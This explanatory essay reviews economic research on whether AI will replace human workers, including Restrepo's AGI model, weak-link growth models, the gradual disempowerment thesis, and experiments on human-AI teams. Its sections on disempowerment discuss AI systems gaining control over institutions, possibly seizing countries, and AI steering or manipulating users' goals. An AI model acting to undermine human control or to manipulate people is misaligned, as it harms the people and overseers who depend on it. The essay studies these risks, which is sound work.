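Horses are a common counterexample to Tabarrok's argument, because they kept a comparative advantage over engines in something and still lost nearly all their work. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. According to a comment on *What About The Horses?*, horses had done well for a while after steam engines and trains arrived, which made their work more productive. Tractors and motor vehicles then replaced them.

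Machines really did go from complementing horses to replacing them. Demand for horses during the railway boom was a poor guide to demand in the twentieth century. The same comment adds that economists often assume a fixed number of workers when they reason about comparative advantage, whereas manufacturers could always build more engines.

Tabarrok gives three reasons why people will fare better than horses did. He thinks AI will not be a near-perfect substitute for people, the way engines were for horses. People can also use new technology and capital to become more productive, which horses could not do. And people own the machines, so they can spend the gains on goods and services that other people produce. But he concedes that his argument is not a mathematical deduction and that rising wages are not guaranteed everywhere and always.

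*You are not a horse* also disputes the assumption that AI will be a perfect substitute for people. It accepts that if AI were, any cost advantage would lead employers to use only AI, but it objects that this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption. The objection is fair, but it applies to the optimists as well. Anyone who denies that AI will become a near-perfect substitute is forecasting what AI will be able to do, and comparative advantage doesn't help with that forecast.

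Another difference is that engines did not make horses much cheaper to keep, whereas AI could make many of the things people need cheaper. A comment on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* raises this as a weakness in the analogy. Money wages could fall a long way and still be enough to live on if the price of necessities fell just as fast. Again, the concern is that prices might not fall for goods that AI cannot easily make more of.

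Ownership may be the biggest difference, but it protects people through their wealth rather than their work. Byrnes argues that people who own enough capital, or receive enough government support, will do fine whether or not anyone employs them. *What will remain for people to do* expects some paid work to survive even if machines are better at everything, because customers will want a person to do it. Chess players, for example, still earn money although computers play far better. But these jobs circulate money that people already have, and Byrnes writes that if people had no other income, their combined wealth would dwindle as they bought goods and services from AI.

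### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo builds the most general model of what pay would look like in this situation. He assumes that people learn how to do each kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute (computing power), though some jobs may need so much that nobody bothers to automate them. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit. For physical jobs, he counts the energy that robots need along with the compute.

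He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Unless more of it gets done, either output stops growing or the work becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include growing food, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without any more supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within limits. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work might be supplementary, though he says the boundary will depend on what people in the future want.

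In the model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose people grow all the food and machines do everything else. As compute grows, the machines produce more of everything else, but no more food. The value of farm work therefore keeps rising until it exceeds the cost of doing the same work with compute, which is assumed to be finite. The owners of compute then move some of their compute into farming. People may keep farming alongside the machines, but their labour no longer limits growth.

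Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which never required both sides to specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices. In the example of the meals, copyable machines are like the large country. They make both reports and meals, and their cost of making a meal determines what a human cook can earn.

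Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute that the worker saves. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + S)

where Q is all the compute in the economy, S is the compute it would take to reproduce everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Human work and compute are now added together. Before AGI they might have been multiplied, so that more compute made every worker more productive. After it, more compute means more output but doesn't raise anyone's wage. Each person does the job that saves the most compute and earns the value of that saving, just as the cook earned a tenth of the cost of an hour of machine time.

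This limit also applies to supplementary work. If the work paid more than the cost of automating it, somebody would automate it. It stays with people because enough of them are willing to do it for less than that cost. The jobs could still be stable and familiar, but their wages would not keep rising with the economy.

Labour's share of income is then at most S/(Q + S), which shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and all the world's computers together at about 10²¹, so existing computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If reproducing a person's work took as much calculation as the brain does, compute would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million, or 16 to 23 doublings, to match eight billion people. Labour's share could then be at most half. More efficient algorithms could make this happen much sooner. Without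 them, labour's share could stay high for years after AGI arrives.

Restrepo also finds that average wages would be higher than in an economy without AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone where nobody used AGI. They could produce as much per person there as they did in the old economy. A competitive market already maximises total output, so their move could not raise it. What they produced before moving, which equals what their employers paid them, must therefore be worth at least as much as what they could produce in the zone. So total wages are at least as high as in the old economy, though some workers may earn less.

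This can be reconciled with the ten-cent wage because the cook's pay fell only in dollars. It still bought as many meals as before, and ten times as many reports as the cook could write in an hour. In Restrepo's model, too, the wage keeps its buying power. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AGI economy could also use. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to help increase the supply of both. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and income from land combined would still rise. Wages alone could still fall, however, which would hurt workers who own no land.

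The transition to this economy could be gradual or abrupt. If compute is the bottleneck, employers automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, so wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the bottleneck, there is already enough compute, and a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. People whose skills remain scarce may earn very high wages for a time. When machines take over the last task that depends on such a skill, the wage for that skill drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that can replace it.

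Restrepo takes his title from his final point, that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". The same equation implies that people can still earn high wages, because compute is costly, and that their work makes up a negligible part of what the economy produces.

### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace people at everything. Sports fans, for example, want to see human struggle and achievement, and it is hard to say how much compute would be equivalent. But they think this hardly matters for growth, because output can grow without limit once machines can do enough tasks, even if they can't do all of them. This makes the fall in labour's share more likely, since it can also happen without AI doing everything.

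Their doubts about whether workers would gain are more damaging to Restrepo's argument. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do no work. But workers today already benefit from partial automation, and Thompson and colleagues see no guarantee that full automation would leave them better off than they are now. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's own account of the rough path allows total wages to drop suddenly, so his result does not rule out a loss compared with today.

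They also question the assumption that doubling both compute and labour doubles output. It fails if production needs rare earth minerals or other inputs that neither people nor computers can make. It may also fail because people spend more of their money on health care, education and entertainment as their incomes rise, and because some goods, such as status, are valuable because others don't have them. In Restrepo's model, workers are paid the full value of what they add to output. If the owners of AI gained enough political power through their wealth, they might be able to pay workers less.

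Compute may not keep growing either. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor speed improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, though Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach limits too.

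Slow growth in compute would matter because a job that can be automated isn't always worth automating. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people would still make sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They suggest that the economy might settle at a fixed amount of compute. In that case, Q in Restrepo's equation would stop growing, and labour's share would stop falling before it reached zero.

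### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, agree with Restrepo that automating every task would transform the economy, but they expect the last tasks to take a long time to automate. They model production as a chain of essential tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Even if machines did every task but one in unlimited quantities, total output would be no greater than the output of that one task. Economists call tasks that limit total output in this way weak links.

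A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a group of tasks makes up a share s of the economy, and AI becomes infinitely productive at all of them while nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ between tasks, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If half of all paid labour is cognitive, cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy, and infinitely productive AI in all of it would raise output by just under a fifth. This estimate is sensitive to σ. Output would rise by 50 per cent if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

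To estimate the future pace from past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in several American industries and judge when machines took over each one. Combining its answers with official statistics, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. On this account, the main benefit of automation is that it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. They call the measurement "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the difference between the two rates of improvement in private business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year, instead of 3.6.

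In the model's projections, if AI continues the historical pattern of private business, the growth of income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

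Workers' eventual earnings depend on those last tasks. If machines can eventually do all of them, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent, as it does in Restrepo's model. If 3 per cent of tasks stay human forever, labour's share climbs towards 100 per cent, as it did at an elasticity of 0.5 in the table, and growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at their work. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, capital's share would settle at a little over a third.

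Restrepo's result depends on the premise that every bottleneck task can be done with a finite amount of compute, and Jones and Tonetti show what changes if some can't. If some tasks always need people, augmentation that makes people better at those tasks raises the growth of the whole economy. If machines can do everything, a worker who becomes twice as productive can earn twice as much, but labour's share still falls to zero as compute grows. Jones and Tonetti's assumption that people improve by 0.5 per cent a year is based on little more than their own judgement.

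Critics mostly argue that the weak links will be automated sooner. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, points out that gains will be slow only if some tasks need many orders of magnitude more computing resources than others. Otherwise machines would automate the last tasks soon after the first. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) similarly ranks tasks by how much compute they need and automates them in that order. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a newer model by Davidson and others allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

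*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. In the fastest scenario in a later draft of their paper, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, while the critic expects at least 30 per cent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a much more cautious earlier draft, which predicted that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary, and such large changes within a few months suggest that the dates are less reliable than the mechanism.

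Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested how evenly AI is improving by asking experienced workers to judge its output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. They found steady improvement across a broad range of tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to complete most text-based tasks to a barely acceptable standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

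This counts against the idea that large parts of office work will remain weak links for long. But the study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, whereas Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work are tasks such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. A success rate of 90 per cent may also be too low where one failure spoils everything else, so a person might still have to check the results.

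Slow growth would also not mean more time to deal with the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can do great damage. For example, somebody could attack the financial system with AI that is superhuman only at programming. Growth figures may also be a poor guide to the longer-term outcome. If AI follows the historical pattern of private business, the next 75 years look the same whether labour ends up with all the income or none of it.

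## Whether being useful keeps people in charge

In Restrepo's model, people can earn high wages in an economy that would be barely affected if they all stopped working, so even well-paid workers might have little leverage. If he is wrong, and machines go on needing people for something essential, people still might not stay in charge. Those who need their work might not have to bargain with them, and being able to bargain might not give people a say in what happens.

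### From being needed to having a say

Workers can bargain only if they can withhold their work. Cotton plantations in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no say in how the plantations ran because their owners could punish anyone who refused to work. Competition between workers can also weaken their bargaining position. If a data centre needs ten technicians and a thousand qualified people want the job, it can replace any one technician who refuses to work.

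Workers who can bargain for higher pay may still have little say in decisions. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in the late 1340s and made farm labour scarce. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level. Wages eventually rose anyway, but most farm labourers could not vote for Parliament until 1884.

Even workers who can stop production may control very little. If the ten technicians were irreplaceable, they could perhaps block a use of AI they objected to by threatening to switch off the data centre. But to set the AI systems' goals, they would also have to understand what the systems were doing and agree on what they should do instead.

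People have authority without being useful just as often. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and someone who inherits most of a company's shares can replace its managers without ever having had a job. If law and custom can give authority to people who produce nothing, human control might not depend on complementarity. But such authority lasts only as long as others respect the law, and AI might remove some of their reasons for respecting it.

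### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed them. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought. The paper suggests that this second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it, and predicts that both kinds will weaken as AI replaces people.

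Institutions could stop depending on the people they are supposed to serve even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company might replace its staff with AI because a competitor has done so, and a ministry might do the same to save money. Each decision could be sensible on its own, but together they would have this result.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. Most people get their money from work, so if they lost their wages, they would also lose much of their influence as customers. Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

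States have needed people to enforce their orders as well as to pay taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. Automating the work of these people might make it more efficient, but a government would no longer have to worry whether its orders would be obeyed.

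Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, though their argument for the relative form needs fewer assumptions.

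### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion from taxes on workers' wages and spending and 20 billion from taxes on company profits. A strike that halved the work done in a year would cost it about 40 per cent of its revenue. Educating children pays off for this government because they will earn more as adults and pay more tax.

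Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has tripled to 300 billion, but only 15 billion of it comes from workers. The same strike would now cost the government 2.5 per cent of its revenue, and educating children brings in almost nothing.

The citizens may be better off, because the government can afford to pay everyone an income. But they now depend on a government that hardly needs their money. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because protecting people from the economy this way makes them more dependent on the state.

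Suppose the government postpones an election. Thirty years earlier, a refusal to pay taxes, a walkout by officials or a mutiny could have forced it to back down. If AI systems collect taxes, run government offices and police the streets, citizens can still go to court or protest, but they have less to threaten the government with.

The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can be more independent of their citizens, partly because people who pay no taxes take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. They are better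 examples of relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in government.

Norway also has a lot of oil and has remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and relies on them to run the country. No oil state has been able to do without people altogether, so none is a full test of the argument.

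In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine named their version of the argument after the "resource curse" that often affects such states. They expect states and companies that can replace workers with AI to lose their incentive to care about ordinary people. Their main concern is what existing powers would do once they no longer needed anyone else. An earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI would also entrench those powers by making them more effective. Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that even the powerful could eventually lose control.

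### Ownership, votes and law

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could end wages, but doubts that this would leave everyone powerless. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition from more copies should keep those wages low, and governments could take more than half of them. Presidents and company heads would keep their formal powers, and could ask a truthful AI to warn them of any threat to their position.

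On this view, a small number of people would probably end up with power. The post's author guesses that either this or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want is about ten times more likely than a future in which AI does what people want and everyone still loses power.

That is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is little comfort to most people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the ability to work is naturally spread out, because nobody can accumulate brains. Ownership of capital is concentrated, and ownership of AI services is even more so. If power comes from ownership, people who own nothing will have no power unless the law gives it to them.

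Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that both property and redistribution depend on the state, so people would have to rely on it more. The post's author asked why they would rely on it more, since property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that people who lose their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. They added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But another participant pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would move wealth from some people to others, which fits the prediction of concentrated power better than the prediction that everyone will lose power.

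Kulveit also doubts that formal power will continue to bring real power. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and medieval kings could spend the money its forerunners collected, but the present king has almost no say in how taxes are spent. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and without noticing. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to the others. By this analogy, AI systems would first have to seize some countries by force.

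The history supports parts of both arguments. Violence settled whether soldiers and officials would obey the king or Parliament, but the government still acted in the king's name afterwards. A legal title gives its holder power only as far as others are willing to act on it. In a state run by AI systems, the holder's power would depend on whose instructions the systems followed.

Kulveit assumes that the systems would serve their institution's interests and that the officials nominally in charge would be left to approve whatever the systems proposed. The post's author asks why those officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why systems loyal to the state would not pursue its official aims, such as protecting its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. A ruler might take a hundred years of wealth and power in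 return for letting an AI have everything afterwards, and other rulers would then have to make a similar bargain or fall behind.

People might still keep control even if they produce nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of company for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. But somebody has to make sure that AI systems obey courts and elected governments, and people can insist on this more easily while those in power still need their work.

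### Which decisions people can afford to keep

People could reserve some decisions for themselves, whether or not they are better than AI at making them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the aims and rules. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

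Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would work against this restraint, because a company that keeps strict human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on people for its defence or economy will fall behind one that doesn't. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that competition could also work against democracy. He said that if millions of unemployed citizens spent their time demanding a larger share of AI's output, governments that restricted citizens' freedoms might have an advantage over those that didn't.

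The cost of keeping people in charge depends heavily on which decisions they keep. Suppose a company makes a million decisions a day. If a person spent one minute approving each one, the company would need over 2,000 full-time staff to do it. If its directors instead set its aims once a year and kept the power to shut its systems down, that would take them only a few days a year. Competition may therefore put little pressure on people to give up the largest decisions.

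But if AI wrote every report the directors read, they would have no independent way to tell whether the company was following their aims. Employing enough people to check the reports would cost more than holding the annual meeting, and competition would push the company to cut that cost.

A law that applies to every company in a country removes the disadvantage within that country. Removing it between countries requires an agreement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is hopeful about such an agreement because few companies and states lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Truthful AI could also help them negotiate. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that parties who gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the more money a restriction costs, the more reason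 people have to evade it. The paper therefore regards limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out resistance. Both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. He thinks people who lose work or independence are likely to organise against AI, and that countries with different institutions will develop differently. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

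This is a good reason to doubt a smooth worldwide decline. Yet Jedlička's examples also suggest that resistance works better while people are still needed. The writers could stop production because the studios had nobody to replace them, whereas he says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He notes that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better at organising, so resistance may come early enough to matter.

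The evidence for these claims is thin. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and more empirical support. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and how well people can still understand the law. These measurements could show whether human influence is declining. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping such a decline.

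### When the goal depends on what people want

People might also be needed for something other than their abilities. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why people might keep taking part in work with AI, however capable it becomes.

The most familiar argument for people staying in charge is that they can do things AI cannot, or see things differently. In developing a new food, for example, AI might suggest promising recipes while people taste them. Fourati and colleagues do not think this argument is decisive in the long run. People and machines may remain very different, but the differences may stop being useful, because a machine can reproduce what a human ability achieves or get a better result by other means. A sensor that accurately predicted which recipes people would enjoy could replace the tasters.

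Another reason to keep people involved is that taking part can matter for its own sake. A doctor who is responsible for a treatment may need to review and authorise it, and a student learns by working through a proof that a computer could finish in a second. This reason can hold however much AI improves, as long as people still value taking part.

Fourati and colleagues put most weight on what they call target emergence, which occurs in tasks where people do not fully know what they want until they have seen some possibilities. For example, someone asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises that they want a warm neighbourhood café instead. A better picture of a modern coffee shop would not help, because the standard for judging the pictures has changed.

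In an ordinary optimisation problem, the target G stays fixed while the results improve. Fourati and colleagues instead write

G(t+1) = Φ(H(t))

where H(t) is the whole history of the interaction up to round t, and Φ is the process that turns this history into the next target. The interaction may reveal a target that the person already had but could not express. It may make a vague target more precise, or replace it with a different one. They accept that many tasks, such as converting units or formatting references, have fixed targets and can be left to machines.

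One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict where the process would end and draw the neighbourhood café at once. Fourati and colleagues reply that the person might reject the drawing, because they have not yet made the comparisons that would have changed their mind. If the AI adds an explanation that convinces them, the explanation has replaced the comparisons and only shortened the interaction.

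This reply preserves a role for people, but possibly a very small one. By this definition, a person who agrees after hearing one persuasive argument has taken part, even if the AI chose both the argument and the goal. Fourati and colleagues warn that AI could steer many users towards the same few goals, and they call it manipulation when a system undermines people's ability to notice, question or redirect its influence. So even if people's wishes help define the goal, people may not control it.

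The theory does identify a kind of need for people that would remain even as AI became more capable relative to them. A restaurant needs its customers to say what they like, even if they are all terrible cooks. Unlike the need for a person's ability, which ends once something else can do the job, this need lasts as long as somebody has the goal of satisfying people.

But this need depends on people having power. A restaurant can ignore people who have no money, and an AI system can ignore anyone its owners do not want it to serve. Fourati and colleagues limit their theory to goals that rest on a person's own judgement, so they don't explain who will get to have such goals. They have not tested the theory, but they propose experiments in which people with similar aims see different sequences of suggestions, to find out whether those people end up wanting different things.

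### Steering technology towards complements

If usefulness gives people even some leverage, it might be worth deliberately keeping them useful. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made this case in *The Turing Trap* (2022), arguing that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that help people do new things. Imitation makes workers easier to replace, which weakens their economic and political bargaining power. The trap is that people who have lost this power may no longer be able to change how AI is developed.

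In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson based policy proposals on a similar argument. They wanted governments to tax labour and machinery at equal rates, because lighter taxes on machinery encourage companies to automate even when the savings are small. They also proposed limits on the surveillance of workers and public funding for technology that complements human skills. In the introduction to *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine likewise propose technology that keeps people economically relevant, together with stronger democratic institutions, as a way to change the incentives of the powerful.

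Most of these measures would change how companies use AI rather than how fast its abilities grow. Equal taxes might persuade a law firm to give its junior lawyers a model instead of replacing them with it, but next year's model could be good enough to make replacement worthwhile even at equal tax rates. Research funding could slow the growth of AI's abilities if it drew money and talent away from general-purpose systems, but a tool that helps an electrician find faults may need much the same abilities as a machine that finds them alone.

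Steering could still give people more time by raising human ability or delaying the point at which replacing them becomes cheaper. They could use that time, while they still have leverage, to write their authority into law and build it into the design of AI systems.

Governments could also keep people employed after machines outperform them, for example by requiring a doctor's signature or subsidising human work, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest for key sectors. But if workers are needed only because of a regulation, their threat to strike is weak, because the government can end the strike by changing the regulation. Their usefulness would depend on political authority, so it could not secure people's hold on that authority.

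## Experiments on people and AI working as a team

If people's leverage depends partly on their usefulness, it matters whether they can improve the work of a machine that is better than they are. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people and AI systems do a task together. In theory, a person can improve a stronger machine's results only if the two make mistakes on different cases and somebody can tell whose answer to use.

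### How the weaker partner can help

The doctor in the earlier example read 80 per cent of scans correctly, and her software read 90 per cent correctly. Suppose she is no more likely to misread a scan when the software misreads it too. Out of 1,000 scans, the software gets 100 wrong, and the doctor gets 80 of those right. She also misreads 180 of the 900 that the software gets right. They therefore disagree about 260 scans. If somebody could always tell which one was right, the two together would get 980 scans right.

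In practice the doctor has to guess when the software is wrong. If she has the final say, the team beats the software only when she corrects more of its answers than she spoils. Suppose she catches 60 of its mistakes but also overrules it 40 times when it was right. The team then gets 920 scans right, more than the software alone. If she wrongly overrules it 100 times instead, the team gets 860 right, which is the 86 per cent in the earlier example.

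This gets harder as the software improves. If it reaches 98 per cent while the doctor stays at 80, it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 scans, and she reads 16 of those scans correctly. She also misreads 196 scans that the software gets right, so they disagree on 212, and she is right in about one disagreement in 13. If she still catches three-quarters of the mistakes she could catch, she corrects 12. The team then beats the software alone only if she wrongly overrules it on fewer than 12 of the 196 scans. Before the software improved, she could have wrongly overruled it on 59 of 180 and the team would still have done better.

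*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves more generally that synergy depends on either partner being able to identify and correct the other's mistakes. It also cites an earlier proof that a rule based only on each partner's overall accuracy generally can't produce synergy. A doctor who always defers to the software because it is right more often will be exactly as accurate as the software. To do better, she has to judge case by case whether to defer.

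In data from seven clinical studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI less when it is much better than they are, and this can prevent synergy. A better AI therefore leaves people fewer mistakes to find and may also make people worse at finding them. But synergy was still possible even when people tended to accept the AI's answers uncritically, as long as they and the AI made mistakes on different cases.

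### When a person counts the same evidence twice

A doctor and her software often look at the same scan, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook this.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. Taken alone, a flag from either means the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If both flag the same patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83 per cent. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5 per cent. A doctor who mistakes the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion will wrongly put the chance at 83 per cent. Amin and colleagues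 call this mistake correlation neglect.

The model treats evidence as a large pool of small, equally informative cues, such as test results and things the patient mentioned. The person and the AI each have some of these cues and use them to estimate an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the AI uses 50 cues and the doctor knows 30 of them, λ is 0.6.

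The model measures performance by the average squared error of the estimate, so lower is better:

- Person alone: 1/(P + H)
- AI alone: 1/(P + A)
- Person using the AI: 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

H, A and P are the precision of the person's evidence, of the AI's evidence, and of what anybody would know beforehand. Precision is the inverse of the error variance, and in this model it rises in proportion to the number of cues. The first term in the last formula is the error the person would make if the AI's cues were all new to them. The second is the error added by overlap between the person's cues and the AI's.

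Suppose the doctor has 100 cues, what anybody would know beforehand is worth another 100, and 100 cues make one unit of precision. With an overlap of 60 per cent, the best choice changes twice as the AI improves:

| AI's cues | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor using the AI | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Doctor alone |
| 80 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | Doctor using the AI |
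| 150 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone |

The weak AI misleads the doctor slightly because only 8 of its 20 cues are new to her, and she counts the other 12 twice. The strong AI already has 90 of her 100 cues, so she can add only 10. But she gives her own opinion the weight of all 100 cues, which pulls the AI's better estimate towards hers.

There are therefore two thresholds. With an overlap above one half, the AI starts to help when its precision passes (P + H)(2λ − 1). Below one half, even a weak AI helps. The AI is better left alone once its own error falls below the error of the person using it. Complementarity is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. For the doctor with 100 cues, the range between the thresholds shrinks quickly as the overlap grows:

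| Overlap | AI starts to help the doctor | AI does better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | At any strength | Above 256 cues |
| 50% | At any strength | Above 141 cues |
| 60% | Above 40 cues | Above 121 cues |
| 70% | Above 80 cues | Above 106 cues |
| 75% or more | Not before it outperforms her | Above 100 cues |

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays about the same from one generation of AI to the next, as long as each generation draws on the same kinds of source. A better model collects more cues, but the person will already know roughly the same proportion of them. In any one profession, then, AI would reach the range in which the team is best and later improve beyond it.

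The person can also move the range by improving. If the doctor doubled her cues to 200 and the overlap stayed at 60 per cent, the team would be best while the AI had between 60 and 259 cues, instead of between 40 and 121. This is a small example of relative capability growth, since she stays useful for longer only if she keeps learning while the AI improves.

Amin and colleagues call full automation inevitable if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. But their set-up allows exceptions, because an AI can run out of cues. Suppose it can reach only 200 cues, and the doctor already knows 50 of them. With that 25 per cent overlap, the AI would need more than 256 cues to do better alone, which is more than it can ever reach. This might happen where much depends on physical examination, although new sensors could give the AI access to more evidence.

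The case for leaving the person out also depends entirely on correlation neglect. A person who knew exactly which evidence was shared would count it once, and the AI could never make their estimates worse. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, designing displays that separate it from new information, and building AI that predicts what people miss. They leave measuring the overlap in real professions to future work, so nobody knows which row of the table applies to radiology or law.

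### The experiments up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The review reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. This puts tasks with different scoring systems on one scale. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

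On average, the teams did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points on such a test. They did worse than the better of the human and the AI, with a g of −0.23, or a loss of 2.3 points. The uncertainty range for the second figure is −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

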